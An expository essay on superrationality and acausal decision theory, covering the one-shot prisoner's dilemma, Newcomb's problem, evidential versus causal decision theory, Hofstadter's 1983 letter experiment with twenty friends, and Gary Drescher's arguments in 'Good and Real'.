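# Deciding by what one's choice implies about the choices of others

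## One-shot games and the ways one choice can bear on another

Game theory studies choices whose results also depend on what other people choose. Its standard advice is to treat everyone else's choice as fixed and pick the best reply. Some philosophers and computer scientists think this advice goes wrong when the players closely resemble or can predict one another, because a player who changes her mind then has reason to expect the others to choose differently too. In *Metamagical Themas*, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter (1985) called one version of this idea superrationality. Decision theorists have since developed several more, and much of the argument concerns one small game.

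### The prisoner's dilemma

In early 1950, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation persuaded two colleagues to play the game now called the prisoner's dilemma a hundred times in a row. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), the mathematician Albert Tucker then gave the game a story to explain it to an audience of psychologists. In the story, a prosecutor holds two accomplices in separate cells and offers both the same terms. In the version in Hofstadter's *The Prisoner's Dilemma, Computer Tournaments and the Evolution of Cooperation* (1983), each serves two years if both stay silent and four if both confess. If only one confesses, he goes free and the other serves five.

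Subtracting each prison sentence from five gives the usual payoff table. Staying silent counts as cooperating with the accomplice, and confessing counts as defecting. Each cell lists Row's payoff first, then Column's.

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| Row cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Row defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The numbers stand for whatever the players care about, which need not be their own comfort. If Row cares what happens to Column, her score already reflects that, so assuming she is kind does not resolve the dilemma.

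Row can reason that defecting is better for her whatever Column does. If he cooperates, she gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If he defects, she gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Game theorists say that defecting *dominates* cooperating, meaning that it gives a better result whatever the other players do. Column is in the same position, so he defects too, and they each get 1 when they could each have had 3. To reason this way, Row has to know her own payoffs, but she needs no opinion about how clever Column is or what he is likely to do.

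Mutual defection is also the game's only *Nash equilibrium*, a set of choices from which no player gains by changing alone. If both players cooperate, either can raise their payoff from 3 to 5 by defecting. If only one cooperates, that player can raise their payoff from 0 to 1 by defecting. If both defect, a player who switches alone drops from 1 to 0. The test for a Nash equilibrium changes only one player's choice at a time, so it never compares mutual cooperation with mutual defection, which differ in both players' choices.

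Other games can have several equilibria. In the stag hunt, two hunters get 4 each if they hunt a stag together. A hunter who goes after hares gets 3 whatever the other does, and one who hunts the stag alone gets nothing. Hunting the stag together and both hunting hares are each equilibria, so the test does not rule out either. The prisoner's dilemma has only one equilibrium, mutual defection, which makes it a hard case for anyone defending cooperation.

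Arguments from dominance can go badly wrong, however. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* has the example of a student who reasons that he will either pass his exam or fail it, and that studying is wasted effort either way, so he had better not study. He overlooks that whether he passes depends on whether he studies. Textbooks such as *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* therefore require that the states listed across the top of a decision table be independent of the acts listed down the side. Row's argument for defecting has to meet the same requirement, so Column's choice must be independent of Row's. Sidney Nagel, one of the friends to whom Hofstadter put the dilemma, assumed that it was: "I might as well consider that everything else is already fixed". Whether he was entitled to assume this depends on what "independent" means, because Column's choice can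 depend on Row's in more than one way.

### Four ways for choices to hang together

The most familiar way one choice can bear on another is causation. Row's act may affect what Column does, because Column sees it before he moves or because the two will meet again. David Hume described two farmers whose corn ripens a day apart. Each could help the other with the harvest, but both lose their crops because they do not trust each other. Seeing the other's move does not solve the problem, because a farmer who has already received help does better by staying at home the next day. His neighbour foresees this and never offers the help.

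Repeating the game can give Row a reason to cooperate. Suppose Column cooperates until Row first defects, and then always defects. If Row defects from the start, she gets 5 points in the first round and 1 in each later round, while steady cooperation earns her 3 each time. After three rounds she would have 7 points from defecting or 9 from cooperating, and the gap widens from there. If both players know which round is the last, however, the standard argument for defecting applies again. They will defect in the last round whatever has happened, so cooperating in the round before it cannot secure later cooperation, and the same reasoning extends back to the first round. An enforceable contract changes the payoffs directly. A fine of more than two points for defecting would make cooperation the better reply to either choice.

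Existing theories of rational choice can explain cooperation that depends on repeated play or contracts, because Row considers the effects of her act, including how it affects what Column does. These cases can therefore be set aside. Flood and Dresher's players did not defect constantly over their hundred rounds, but John Nash pointed out early on, in written comments, that it might still be rational to defect in a game played once. The remaining case is the one-shot game, as in another of Hofstadter's illustrations, where two people exchange sealed bags in a forest and never deal with each other again.

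Even then, Row's choice can be *evidence* of Column's. If a coin of unknown bias lands heads, there is some reason to expect heads on the next toss, because both tosses reflect the bias, although the first does not affect the second. Similarly, a medical condition may produce both a craving and a later illness, so that giving in to the craving is evidence of the illness but does not cause it. If Row and Column had similar upbringings, or belong to a population in which most people choose alike, Row can learn something about Column's choice from her own. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, there is empirical support for the hypothesis that people often judge what others will do from their own tendencies.

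A tighter link exists when both players run the same reasoning. The main example in the essay *Can you control the past?* is a prisoner's dilemma between two perfect copies of one deterministic program, which receive exactly the same inputs. The copies don't communicate, but they cannot give different answers. Each copy's choice is therefore also evidence about the other's, and of the strongest kind. The copies agree because each goes through the same deliberation, and they would agree whatever it concluded, whereas the craving and the illness go together because of something that was there before the patient began to deliberate. One of the main disputes in the field is whether that difference should matter to a rational player.

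Finally, Column may *predict* Row's choice and act on his prediction. The philosopher David Gauthier called players "transparent" if others can see their intentions completely. No human being is transparent, but people guess one another's intentions often enough to count as translucent, and firms or governments that have to deliberate in public may be easier to read. Prediction is partly causal, since Row's character or habits of reasoning affect what Column expects of her. But once he has acted on his prediction, nothing she does can change what he predicted or did. Some causal decision theorists therefore accept that it can be rational to cultivate a disposition in advance even though the act it later leads to is irrational.

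The links overlap in practice. Lewis (1979) observed in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* that one way to predict a person is to build a replica of her and watch what it does. In that case, prediction and shared reasoning are the same link. They are still worth distinguishing, because someone who reasons nothing like a player can sometimes predict her choice.

### The dilemma against a twin

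The cleanest test is a one-shot prisoner's dilemma in which the other player is a *twin*: someone who reasons exactly as Row does, and so chooses as she does in the same situation. Both players know this. They sit in separate rooms and cannot communicate. Lewis credits the case to the philosopher Robert Nozick. (The twins are twins in thought only. Psychologists have also run the game with actual siblings, and found that twins cooperate more often than strangers, but nothing suggests that the siblings get there by the reasoning at issue here.)

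The case for cooperating is that the players will do the same thing, so two of the table's four cells will not occur. Row will therefore get 3 if she cooperates and 1 if she defects.

The case for defecting is the dominance argument again. As Joyce (2016) puts the standard line in *Causal decision theory*, what Row does will not affect what Twin does. Twin has either confessed or kept quiet, and in either case Row spends less time in jail if she confesses. Objecting that Row and Twin will not choose differently does not answer this argument. A defender of dominance can agree and still maintain that, given what Twin is in fact doing, Row would have done better by confessing.

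### Newcomb's problem

In 1969, Nozick published a puzzle that separates the same two lines of thought but has no second player with anything to gain. He named it after the physicist William Newcomb, who invented it. An agent faces two boxes. One is transparent and holds $1,000. The other is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take both boxes or only the opaque one. A reliable predictor has already forecast her choice and put the million in the opaque box only if it predicted that she would take that box alone. She knows all of this.

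| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| She takes one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| She takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Taking both boxes dominates, because the money is already in place and she gets $1,000 more in each column. But if she is 99% confident that the forecast is right, whichever choice she makes, her expected payoff is $990,000 for taking one box and $11,000 for taking both. Two rules that almost everyone accepts, to prefer a dominant act and to prefer the act with the higher expected value, therefore give opposite answers. The structure is so close to that of the twin case that Lewis considered them the same puzzle.

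### Evidential and causal decision theory

The conflict led philosophers to distinguish two ways of calculating expected value. Both average how good an act's possible results would be, weighting each result by its probability, but they use different probabilities. A stands for an act, S for a state of the world (such as "Twin cooperates"), u(A, S) for how good it is to do A when S holds, and Σ for the sum over all states.

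*Evidential decision theory* is the rule that an act is to be judged by what one should expect, given that one does it. Its formula, which Brad Armendt traces to Richard Jeffrey's work of 1965, uses ordinary conditional probability:

V(A) = Σ P(S | A) × u(A, S)

Here P(S | A) is the probability of S given that one does A. It reflects everything that A indicates about S, whether or not A influences S.

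*Causal decision theory* is the rule that an act is to be judged by what it would bring about. Robert Stalnaker proposed a formula for it in a letter to Lewis in 1972, and Allan Gibbard and William Harper developed it and made it public:

U(A) = Σ P(if A were done, S would hold) × u(A, S)

The probability is now that of a conditional statement about what would happen if the agent did a given act. Gibbard and Harper (1981), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, start from the idea that a sensible person asks what would happen if she did each act she is considering. Causal decision theorists evaluate the conditional by holding fixed whatever the act cannot influence. If the agent cannot influence whether S holds, the probability that S would hold if she did A is the probability of S. Lewis later reached the same result in standard cases by averaging over hypotheses about how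 the things the agent cares about depend causally on her act.

For the student and his exam the formulas agree, because studying both indicates a pass and helps to produce one. Against a twin they come apart. Take the evidential formula first. If Row is certain of the match, then P(Twin cooperates | Row cooperates) is 1 and P(Twin cooperates | Row defects) is 0, so that

V(cooperate) = 1 × 3 + 0 × 0 = 3

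V(defect) = 0 × 5 + 1 × 1 = 1

and she should cooperate. She does not need certainty. If she gives probability p to a match whichever way she chooses, cooperating is worth 3p and defecting 5 − 4p, and cooperating comes out ahead once p exceeds 5/7, or about 71%.

For the causal formula, let q be the probability that Twin cooperates. Row has no influence on him, so q stays the same whichever act she is considering:

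U(cooperate) = 3q

U(defect) = 5q + 1 × (1 − q) = 1 + 4q

Defecting is better by 1 + q, which is positive for every possible q. The players' similarity makes no difference, since p does not appear in the calculation. Lewis explicitly accepted that it is rational to defect however alike the players are, and however certain they are of choosing alike.

The two sides can agree on all the facts of the case and still disagree about which of them should guide Row. An evidential decision theorist can grant that Row has no effect on Twin, and a causal decision theorist can grant that Row will get 1 if she defects and that any other result would be very surprising. Some philosophers accept neither theory. Kment, in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, holds that cases like Newcomb's favour the causal theory, that some of Arif Ahmed's examples favour the evidential one, and that a new account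 is needed to get all of them right.

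## Hofstadter's argument from shared reasoning

In his June 1983 column for *Scientific American*, Hofstadter defended cooperation without using either formula. He argued that rational players in the same position will reach the same conclusion, and that a player who notices this should cooperate, even in a game played once against people she cannot contact. He had already tried the game on twenty friends.

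### The letter

Hofstadter asked each friend for a single letter, C or D. He would use it as that person's move in nineteen separate prisoner's dilemmas, one against each of the others, and the magazine would pay the usual 5, 3, 1 and 0 in dollars. If n of the other nineteen cooperate, a player's total is

cooperate: 3n

defect: 5n + (19 − n) = 19 + 4n

Defecting therefore pays 19 + n dollars more, whatever the others do. Yet everyone gets $57 if all twenty cooperate and only $19 if all twenty defect. A lone defector would collect $95 and leave the others with $54 each.

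The friends were to make as much money as they could for themselves, without caring whether anyone else made more. They could not consult each other or count on sharing the winnings later. Hofstadter also told them that they were all very bright, and about equally so. In a postscript he asked them to imagine that the other nineteen had already answered, then to imagine learning that the others hadn't, and asked whether they would want to change their letter.

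### The argument

Hofstadter hoped that his friends would reason as follows.

1. Every player faces the same choice with the same payoffs, and decides by reasoning alone.
2. A valid argument is valid for everyone, so if reasoning settles what to do, it settles it the same way for every player.
3. Every rational player will find that answer, and can rely on the others to find it too.
4. So either everyone will cooperate or everyone will defect.
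5. Each player gets $57 if everyone cooperates and $19 if everyone defects.
6. Each player prefers $57, so the rational choice is to cooperate.

Hofstadter used a division problem to explain why the players must agree. A schoolgirl in New Hampshire and a schoolboy in California each divide 507 by 13. Both get 39, although neither influences the other. Before she starts, the girl can be sure that he will get the same answer as she does. Hofstadter thought "choose" was a misleading word for what his friends had to do, since children don't choose the answer to a division problem. He preferred to say that if reasoning leads one player to C, it will lead everyone to C, because the players are alike as far as rational thinking goes.

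He applied this even to a player who has the others' answers in front of her in sealed envelopes. She may think that she might as well defect, since nothing she does now can alter them. Hofstadter replied by supposing that the girl is about to seal 49 in her envelope when she checks her work and corrects it to 39. She now believes that the other envelopes contained 39 all along, not that their numbers have changed. In the same way, a player who is persuaded to switch from D to C should expect to find Cs in the envelopes.

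He uses another comparison to answer players who hope to defect while the others cooperate. You and Jane have the same taste in music, and two concerts, A and B, fall on the same night. You want to hear A, so you hope that Jane will go to B and tell you about it. But her report would be valuable only because her taste matches yours, which is also why she will go to A. Similarly, a player who thinks she has found a good reason to defect should expect equally rational players to have found it too.

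Hofstadter's argument requires players who are rational, who count on each other to be rational, who count on each other to count on everyone being rational, and so on. He called such players *superrational*. He thought they only had to see that their situation was symmetric and ask which choice would be better for each of them if everyone made it, without working through the endless series of beliefs about beliefs.

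Demski explains in *Superrationality* that Hofstadter coined the word "superrationality" to avoid fighting economists and game theorists over the meaning of "rational". Hofstadter worked from examples and never published a full theory. Others have since built formal versions, and Fourny (2017) proved that his own equilibrium coincides with superrationality in symmetric games. Hofstadter's column and its sequels also introduced the Platonia Dilemma, the Luring Lottery and Wolf's Dilemma, which raise further problems about coordination.

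The argument predates Hofstadter's name for it. Howard (1988), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, traced it to Anatol Rapoport, who proposed it in 1966 but did not press it strongly and later supported a different solution. Lawrence Davis discussed it in 1977, and Roy Sorensen published a related argument in 1985. Howard found the argument unusual and compared it to A. J. Ayer's example of a Calvinist who abstains from sin in order to have been saved.

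### Choosing at random

In the argument so far, each player can choose only C or D. One of the friends, Chris Morgan, decided by flipping a coin, and Hofstadter checked whether superrational players could do better by choosing at random.

Suppose two players each cooperate with the same probability p, using separate dice. Both cooperate with probability p², and a player then gets 3. She defects alone with probability p(1 − p) and gets 5. She cooperates alone with the same probability and gets nothing. Both defect with probability (1 − p)², and she gets 1. Her expected payoff is therefore

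3p² + 5p(1 − p) + (1 − p)² = 1 + 3p − p²

Each player's expected payoff is $1 when p is 0, $2.25 when both players flip coins, and $3 when p is 1. It rises with p because its slope, 3 − 2p, is positive for every p between 0 and 1. Superrational players should therefore cooperate with certainty. With twenty players, each plays nineteen such games, so her expected total is nineteen times as large and reaches its maximum of $57 at p = 1.

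The answer depends on the payoffs, though. If a lone defector got 10 instead of 5, each player's expected payoff would be 1 + 8p − 6p², which is highest, at about 3.67, when p is 2/3. That is more than the 3 she would get from certain cooperation. In general, players who share a value of p do best to cooperate for certain only if the payoff for mutual cooperation is at least the average of what a lone defector and a lone cooperator get. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some authors include this condition in the definition of the prisoner's dilemma. Hofstadter's payoffs satisfy it, since 3 is more than the average of 5 and 0.

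### What the friends did

Fourteen of the twenty defected and six cooperated. The defectors got $43 each and the cooperators $15. Each cooperator would have made $24 more by defecting, but even the defectors got $14 less than they would have if all twenty had cooperated.

Most of the defectors Hofstadter quoted relied on some form of dominance. David Policansky, who began his call by asking for his $19, compared the choice to two buttons, one of which always pays more. Robert Axelrod, whose work had shown how well cooperative strategies do in repeated games, saw no reason to cooperate in a single round. Nagel considered everyone else's choice as good as fixed. He lost sleep over the question because he wanted to cooperate but could not find a way to justify it.

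Martin Gardner also defected with regret. He said that defecting would maximise his money and cooperating would maximise his satisfaction, but he did not know which was rational, because each guess about the others seemed to lead to another guess about what they would guess. This regress does not seem to arise in the prisoner's dilemma, since defecting pays more whatever the others guess.

Scott Buresh came closest to the argument Hofstadter was looking for. He assumed that the others were going through the same mental processes as he was. He noticed that he felt like cooperating about a third of the time, so he predicted that six or seven of the twenty would cooperate, which was very accurate. Then he worked out that he would make about three times as much by defecting, and defected. Although he had predicted that most of the others would defect too, he was annoyed to hear that they had.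 Hofstadter objected that Buresh had used his own mind to predict everyone's inclinations but had left out the final calculation. If the others were like him, they would make that calculation too.

Hofstadter thought the cooperators he heard from had the right answer for the wrong reasons. None of them said he was cooperating because the others would reason as he did. The philosopher Daniel Dennett said he would rather be the person who bought the Brooklyn Bridge than the one who sold it. Charles Brenner did not want an international journal to record him as a defector, and Morgan cooperated because his coin came up that way.

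The test did not closely match the argument's conditions. Hofstadter had told his friends that they were bright, but later wished he had also said that they were all rational, that they should set aside moral feelings, and that everyone had been told all this. The replies show that intelligent people do not reliably arrive at his argument unprompted, so it is risky to count on strangers to follow it, but they cannot show that the argument is invalid.

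### Supposing the other choice

A defector can accept much of Hofstadter's argument. Policansky expected all rational players to defect, so he could agree that they will all do the same thing. The argument needs a further step to get from "everyone will choose alike, and each would be better off if everyone cooperated" to "cooperating is rational".

The comparison with arithmetic does not support this step. Suppose the two schoolchildren would each win a prize if 507 divided by 13 came to 49. The girl knows that they will get the same answer, but wanting it to be 49 gives her no reason to think that it is. The envelopes weaken Hofstadter's argument further, because while the girl still has 49 on her sheet, the children who did the sum correctly have 39 on theirs. They agree with her only if she gets it right. So if defecting is the right answer to the prisoner's dilemma, a player who cooperates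 has made a mistake, and she has no reason to expect the others to make the same one.

The game theorist Ken Binmore calls reasoning like Hofstadter's the "fallacy of the twins". He objects that equally rational players make the same choice because each does the rational thing. If one player imagines choosing differently, she is imagining that she is not rational, so she no longer has that reason to expect the others to match her. Binmore accepts no way of comparing the options except finding the best reply to the other players' strategies. In *Why do people cooperate?* (2006), he asks what else a game theorist can do in any game.

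Hofstadter could answer that this assumes what it needs to prove. A player who supposes that she cooperates can also suppose that reason recommends cooperating, rather than that she has made a mistake, and then the others would cooperate as well. He described the result as a benign circle, in which a player who becomes more convinced of her choice should also become more confident that the others will make it. But he admitted that this holds for defection as well as for cooperation. A player convinced that she should defect has just as good a reason to expect everyone to defect, so the circle alone does not favour cooperation.

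The disagreement is about what Row should hold fixed when she imagines choosing differently. She could hold fixed either Column's choice or the assumption that they both reason to the same answer. The table gives Row's payoff in the two-player game when she starts from an outcome where both players chose the same option and imagines switching.

| What Row holds fixed | Both cooperate (3): she imagines defecting | Both defect (1): she imagines cooperating |
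|---|---|---|
| Column's choice | 5 | 0 |
| That they reason alike | 1 | 3 |

If Row holds Column's choice fixed, she gains by abandoning cooperation and loses by abandoning defection, so she would stick only with defecting. If she instead holds their shared reasoning fixed, she would stick only with cooperating. Each method leads to the choice its defenders already favoured, and Row cannot choose between the methods by looking at the payoffs.

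In *Counterfactuals and the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Bonanno asks whether logic can settle the matter. He starts from a minimal definition of rationality, under which a choice is rational if it is best given the player's preferences and beliefs. By this standard, people who sold their homes because they believed the world would end in May 2011 acted rationally, however strange the belief. A player who believes that Column will do whatever she does also acts rationally if she cooperates, so critics have to find fault with her belief.

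Bonanno shows that the belief can at least be coherent. He describes a model with two possible situations, one in which both players cooperate and one in which both defect. Row believes she is in the first. When she supposes that she defects, she thinks of the second, where Column defects too and she does worse, so she is content to cooperate. Her reasoning breaks none of the logical principles for revising beliefs under a supposition, but it does break a further condition, that when Row supposes a different act of her own, she must still consider exactly the same choices by Column possible. Bonanno cites William Harper and Robert Stalnaker, who take this kind of independence to be part of what it means for players to choose separately.

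The case for that condition is that Row cannot influence Column. Hofstadter agreed that she cannot, and said that anyone who feels her decision is independent of the others' should defect. But he denied that a lack of influence was enough to make the decisions independent, so a critic who replies only that Row does not cause Column's choice has not addressed his argument. Hofstadter still needs to explain why Row should hold the shared reasoning fixed, and his comparison with arithmetic does not explain this.

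### What the players must share

The objection about mistakes is much weaker when the players are exact copies, because they would still match even if their shared program contained an error. If Row is a copy and supposes that she cooperates irrationally, she should suppose that her twin does too. A causal decision theorist will still defect, but not because the copies would fail to match. The case of exact copies isn't enough for Hofstadter's argument, because he meant it to cover people who have nothing in common except that they are rational.

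The philosophers Cristina Bicchieri and Mitchell Green use the term "Identicality Assumption" for the premise that the players are identical in some sense. Bonanno lists their 1999 analysis among the few treatments of such games that make the counterfactuals explicit. Identical payoffs are not enough for Hofstadter's argument. Two of his friends, Dorothy and Peter Denning, were married and received the same letter, yet she defected and he cooperated. A defender has to say that the players deliberate alike, and the more closely their deliberation must match, the fewer real games the argument will cover.

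Rational people may not deliberate alike. A critic of the post *Rational Agents Cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma* points out that two rational agents can have different goals and reach their decisions by quite different methods. Their choices must meet certain requirements to count as rational, but more than one choice may meet them. Hofstadter can set aside the point about goals, since he told every player to maximise their own winnings. The point about methods is harder for him, because he needs rationality to determine a single answer. His friend Bob Wolf, a logician, called the game a paradox with no rational solution and said that he would therefore defect. Hofstadter protested that Wolf had no right to a "therefore" if the problem had no logical answer. But Wolf could consistently think that he cannot work out by reason what the others will do, and still notice that he earns more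 by defecting whatever they choose.

Howard thought the problem was the word "rational". Game theorists assume that every player knows the others are rational, but game theory is also supposed to define rational play. Until it does, the assumption has no clear meaning. So Howard assumed instead that the players are computer programs that can read each other's code, which lets a program check whether its opponent is a copy of itself.

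Human players have to guess how many of the others are reasoning as they do. In the discussion of gwern (2012), *Hofstadter's Superrationality*, which shared gwern's transcription of Hofstadter's essays, a reader called orthonormal wrote that he would have cooperated with copies of himself but defected against traditional game theorists and people who cooperate for moral reasons, because neither group's choices would follow from reasoning like his. He would in effect be choosing only for the players who shared his reasoning, so he would need to know how many of them there were.

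The letter's payoffs give the size. Suppose k of the twenty players reason alike, including the one who is deciding, and that c of the rest cooperate for reasons of their own. If the group cooperates, each member gets 3(k − 1) + 3c. If it defects, each member gets 19 + 4c. Cooperating is better only if

3(k − 1) > 19 + c

If nobody outside the group cooperates, a group of players who reason alike needs at least eight members for cooperating to earn them more than defecting. It needs at least ten if six outsiders cooperate, because their cooperation makes defecting more rewarding. If all six actual cooperators acted for unrelated reasons, a superrational player would therefore have needed nine of the other thirteen players to share her reasoning. Hofstadter reported that the crucial step had eluded nearly everyone. orthonormal concluded that defecting had been correct in 1983, although he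 thought he might cooperate with a group that knew the argument well.

Caspar Oesterheld drew the opposite conclusion in a reply to that comment. Someone who comes up with the argument for the first time has no data on what other people do in such games, so her own decision should be strong evidence about whether the others will think of the argument and act on it. Someone who plays today may already have read studies of how people choose, in which case her own decision adds much less to what she knows.

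## Drescher's argument for acting on what one cannot cause

Hofstadter did not explain why a player who imagines switching should keep the players' shared reasoning fixed and let the other player's choice change. The computer scientist Gary Drescher offered an explanation in *Good and Real* (2006) and a shorter version in a talk at the 2009 Singularity Summit, *Choice Machines, Causality, and Cooperation*. He argues that it can make sense to act for the sake of something that one's act cannot change or even cause, as when one cooperates in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma.

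### Choice in a deterministic world

Drescher begins with a worry about free will. If the universe is deterministic, its state at any moment settles everything that happens afterwards, and it can seem that nobody really chooses anything. He imagines a computer program that simulates a small world with agents in it and settles every event there in advance. One of the agents stands between some fruit and a cliff. It works out that it would get the fruit if it went right and fall off the cliff if it went left. It prefers the fruit, so it goes right.

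Drescher counts an agent as making a choice when it considers what would be the case if it took each action, then takes the action whose result it prefers. In *Good and Real*, a 2006 review of the book, Clark quotes a passage in which Drescher compares choosing to the turning of a motor. A motor exerts force even though its motion was predetermined, and Drescher sees no more reason to deny that a predetermined choice took place. An agent that gave up deliberating because the future is fixed would do worse than one that deliberated.

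The agent never goes left, but it has to consider what would happen if it did. Choosing therefore involves supposing things that turn out to be false. Drescher uses the term "would be-if" or *subjunctive* relation for the link between an act and what would be the case if one did it. David Lewis and the computer scientist Judea Pearl each gave a formal account of subjunctive conditionals. Drescher thinks neither account is necessarily the right one for making choices, and most of his examples are meant to show what the right account would have to be like.

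### The raised hand

The agent's step to the right causes it to get the fruit, but Drescher's next example has no such causal link. The example assumes that the universe is deterministic. A state of the whole universe has property P if the laws of physics imply that Drescher's right hand is up a billion years later. On a whim, he would like the state of the universe a billion years ago to have had P. He only has to raise his hand. If he would prefer that it lacked P, he keeps his hand down.

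Raising his hand has no influence on whether the old state had P, but he cannot reasonably raise it and expect the old state to have lacked P. He concludes that he has exactly as much choice about the old state as about his hand, since in a deterministic universe both are already settled. If being settled made it pointless to act for the sake of the old state, it would also make it pointless to move away from the cliff.

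The example is more persuasive with money at stake. Suppose someone will pay Drescher $100 if the old state had P, and raising his hand costs him a cent. A causal decision theorist who holds the whole past fixed must advise him to save the cent, although he is then certain to miss the $100. Arif Ahmed has devised bets much like this one, and Kment counted some of Ahmed's examples in favour of the evidential theory.

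The comparison between the hand and the past has a weakness, however. A reader of the talk's transcript complained that Drescher had misapplied the idea of inalterability. Determinism implies that a different act is incompatible with the laws and the earlier state taken together, but this doesn't make the act impossible, because it still depends on the agent's choice. The reader thought that Drescher's main argument survived this, but a causal decision theorist can object further that Drescher's deliberation causes his hand to move and caused nothing a billion years ago, so he chooses the movement and only learns about the past. To answer her, Drescher has to rely on cases like the bet, where ignoring the link to the past seems plainly unwise.

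### Newcomb's problem with both boxes transparent

In Drescher's version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor takes a detailed snapshot of the agent and her surroundings a few minutes before she chooses. It then runs a simulation faster than real time to see what she will do. If she takes only the opaque box, the snapshot must have captured a state that leads to that choice, so the simulation will have shown it and the million will be there. She cannot influence the snapshot, just as Drescher cannot influence the distant past, but he thinks she should take only the opaque box for the sake of the million.

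Some people who take both boxes reply that Newcomb's problem penalizes rational people, like an exam that gives marks only for wrong answers. Drescher doubts this reply because the student doesn't know how the exam is marked, whereas the agent in Newcomb's problem knows the rule and can take it into account.

He then makes both boxes transparent, so the agent sees what is in them before she chooses. The predictor now simulates what she would do if she saw a million dollars in the large box, and puts the million there only if the simulated agent takes that box alone. An agent's plan has two parts, one for each thing she might see. With a perfect predictor, the plans turn out as follows.

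| If she sees the million | If she sees an empty box | What she finds | What she gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the large box only | Takes the large box only | The million | $1,000,000 |
| Takes the large box only | Takes both | The million | $1,000,000 |
| Takes both | Takes the large box only | An empty box | $0 |
| Takes both | Takes both | An empty box | $1,000 |

One reader thought the third plan made the problem incoherent, because an agent who follows it proves the predictor wrong whatever it does. In replies on the forum LessWrong, Drescher pointed out that, under the rules, the box is empty because she would have taken both boxes if she had seen the million. An empty box is not a prediction of what she will do when she sees it empty.

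Drescher says that the agent should leave the thousand dollars behind even if she sees the million. If she took both boxes, the earlier state of the universe would have been different, the simulation would have shown her taking both, and the large box would have been empty. He accepts that the box is full and that nothing can change this. He also admitted that the advice was too shocking to defend decisively in a short talk.

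Neither of the standard formulas, evidential or causal, supports Drescher here. Once the agent has seen the million, she is certain it is there whichever act she considers. Taking one box is then worth $1,000,000 and taking both is worth $1,001,000 under both formulas. An evidential decision theorist who takes one box in the original problem will therefore take both in this version.

The book also describes a variant with two simulations and a random event, in which the agent finds the large box empty. Drescher argues that she should leave the thousand dollars even then, because her willingness to leave it would have earned her the million if the random event had gone the other way. She can work out which result occurred, but he thinks she should still weigh the two results by their original odds. He finds this easier to justify if the event is quantum and the many-worlds interpretation of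 physics, which the book defends, is correct. Each result then occurs in some branches of the universe, and the original odds describe how the results are distributed across them.

### From correct solvers to cooperation

The prisoner's dilemma lets Drescher drop the perfect predictor and the assumption of determinism. In his version, the players get $99 each if both cooperate and $1 each if both defect. A lone defector gets $100 and a lone cooperator gets nothing. The payoffs are the same as if each player started with a dollar and could give it up so that the other received $99, so defecting always pays exactly one dollar more.

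Drescher assumes that both players can find the correct answer, by which he means the one that maximises a player's own expected payoff, and that both will act on it. He also assumes that each player knows this about the other, knows that the other knows it, and so on.

1. I solve this problem correctly, and so does my opponent.
2. If I were to cooperate, then cooperating would be what correct solvers do, so my opponent would cooperate too.
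3. If I were to defect, my opponent would defect, for the same reason.
4. I would get $99 in the first case and $1 in the second, so I should cooperate.

Like Hofstadter, Drescher compares this to arithmetic, but he also gives a reason why a player should treat her opponent's choice as varying with her own. When he considers whether to raise his hand, he treats the distant past as varying with his act, because the laws of physics connect them. In the dilemma, the players' choices are connected because both players are solving the same problem correctly.

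The connection through physical law is more secure than the one between the players. The laws of physics hold whether or not he raises his hand, but if the problem has only one correct answer, only one of the players' possible choices can be correct. If that choice is to defect, a player who imagines cooperating is imagining a mistake, and Binmore's objection applies again.

Drescher's definition of "correct" does not settle this, because the expected payoff of cooperating depends on what the opponent would do if the player cooperated, and the two sides disagree about that. Drescher therefore needs some independent reason to assume that the opponent would cooperate too.

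Drescher derives that reason from the standpoint of one player, not by treating the players as a single person. In a discussion with the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, he considered a dilemma between the two of them. He hesitated to identify himself with the reasoning they shared, because it would favour neither man, whereas he would want points for himself and not for Yudkowsky. He wanted to start as one particular player and work out that if he cooperated, Yudkowsky would too.

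Unlike Newcomb's predictor, which gains nothing when its forecast is wrong, a player gains a dollar if she can defect while her opponent still cooperates. She therefore has a motive to look for a line of thought that he will miss. A defender of Drescher can treat the decision to look for one as part of what the players have in common, so that if she starts looking for a way to defect, she should expect him to start looking as well. This works only if the players are alike in that respect too.

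Drescher concedes that his argument requires Hofstadter's assumption of superrationality. He hopes that a weaker subjunctive relation might still justify cooperation between ordinary people, but he knows of no satisfactory treatment of the question and leaves it open.

His payoffs would make it easy for an evidential decision theorist to cooperate. If a player gives probability p to her opponent matching her, whichever way she chooses, then

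V(cooperate) = 99p

V(defect) = p + 100(1 − p) = 100 − 99p

Cooperating is better once p exceeds 100/198, or about 50.5%, compared with 71% for the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. But Drescher cannot adopt this calculation as it stands, because he does not think every correlation gives an agent a reason to act. He would first have to explain when a loose resemblance between two people's reasoning connects their choices in a way that does give such a reason.

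### Helping people who cannot return the help

Drescher grants that two players are seldom as symmetric in real life as they are in his dilemma. He thinks the argument still applies more widely, because the person I help need not be the person who helps me. My decision whether to help one person may be symmetric with a third person's decision whether to help me.

Suppose Ann, Ben and Carla each have a dollar. Ann can give up hers so that Ben receives $99, Ben can do the same for Carla, and Carla can do the same for Ann. They each end up with $99 if everyone gives and $1 if nobody does. Ben can do nothing for Ann, but Carla faces the same decision about Ann as Ann faces about Ben. If Ann and Carla reason alike, Ann can expect that Carla would give if Ann did, whether or not Carla ever finds out what Ann did.

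Drescher also says that Ann should give even if she already knows that Carla has given. He compares this to the transparent boxes, where the agent acts for the sake of a million dollars that she can already see. Anyone who would take both of those boxes will also want to keep the dollar once Carla's $99 has arrived. Giving is easier to defend when Ann doesn't yet know what Carla has done, because an evidential decision theorist could accept it too.

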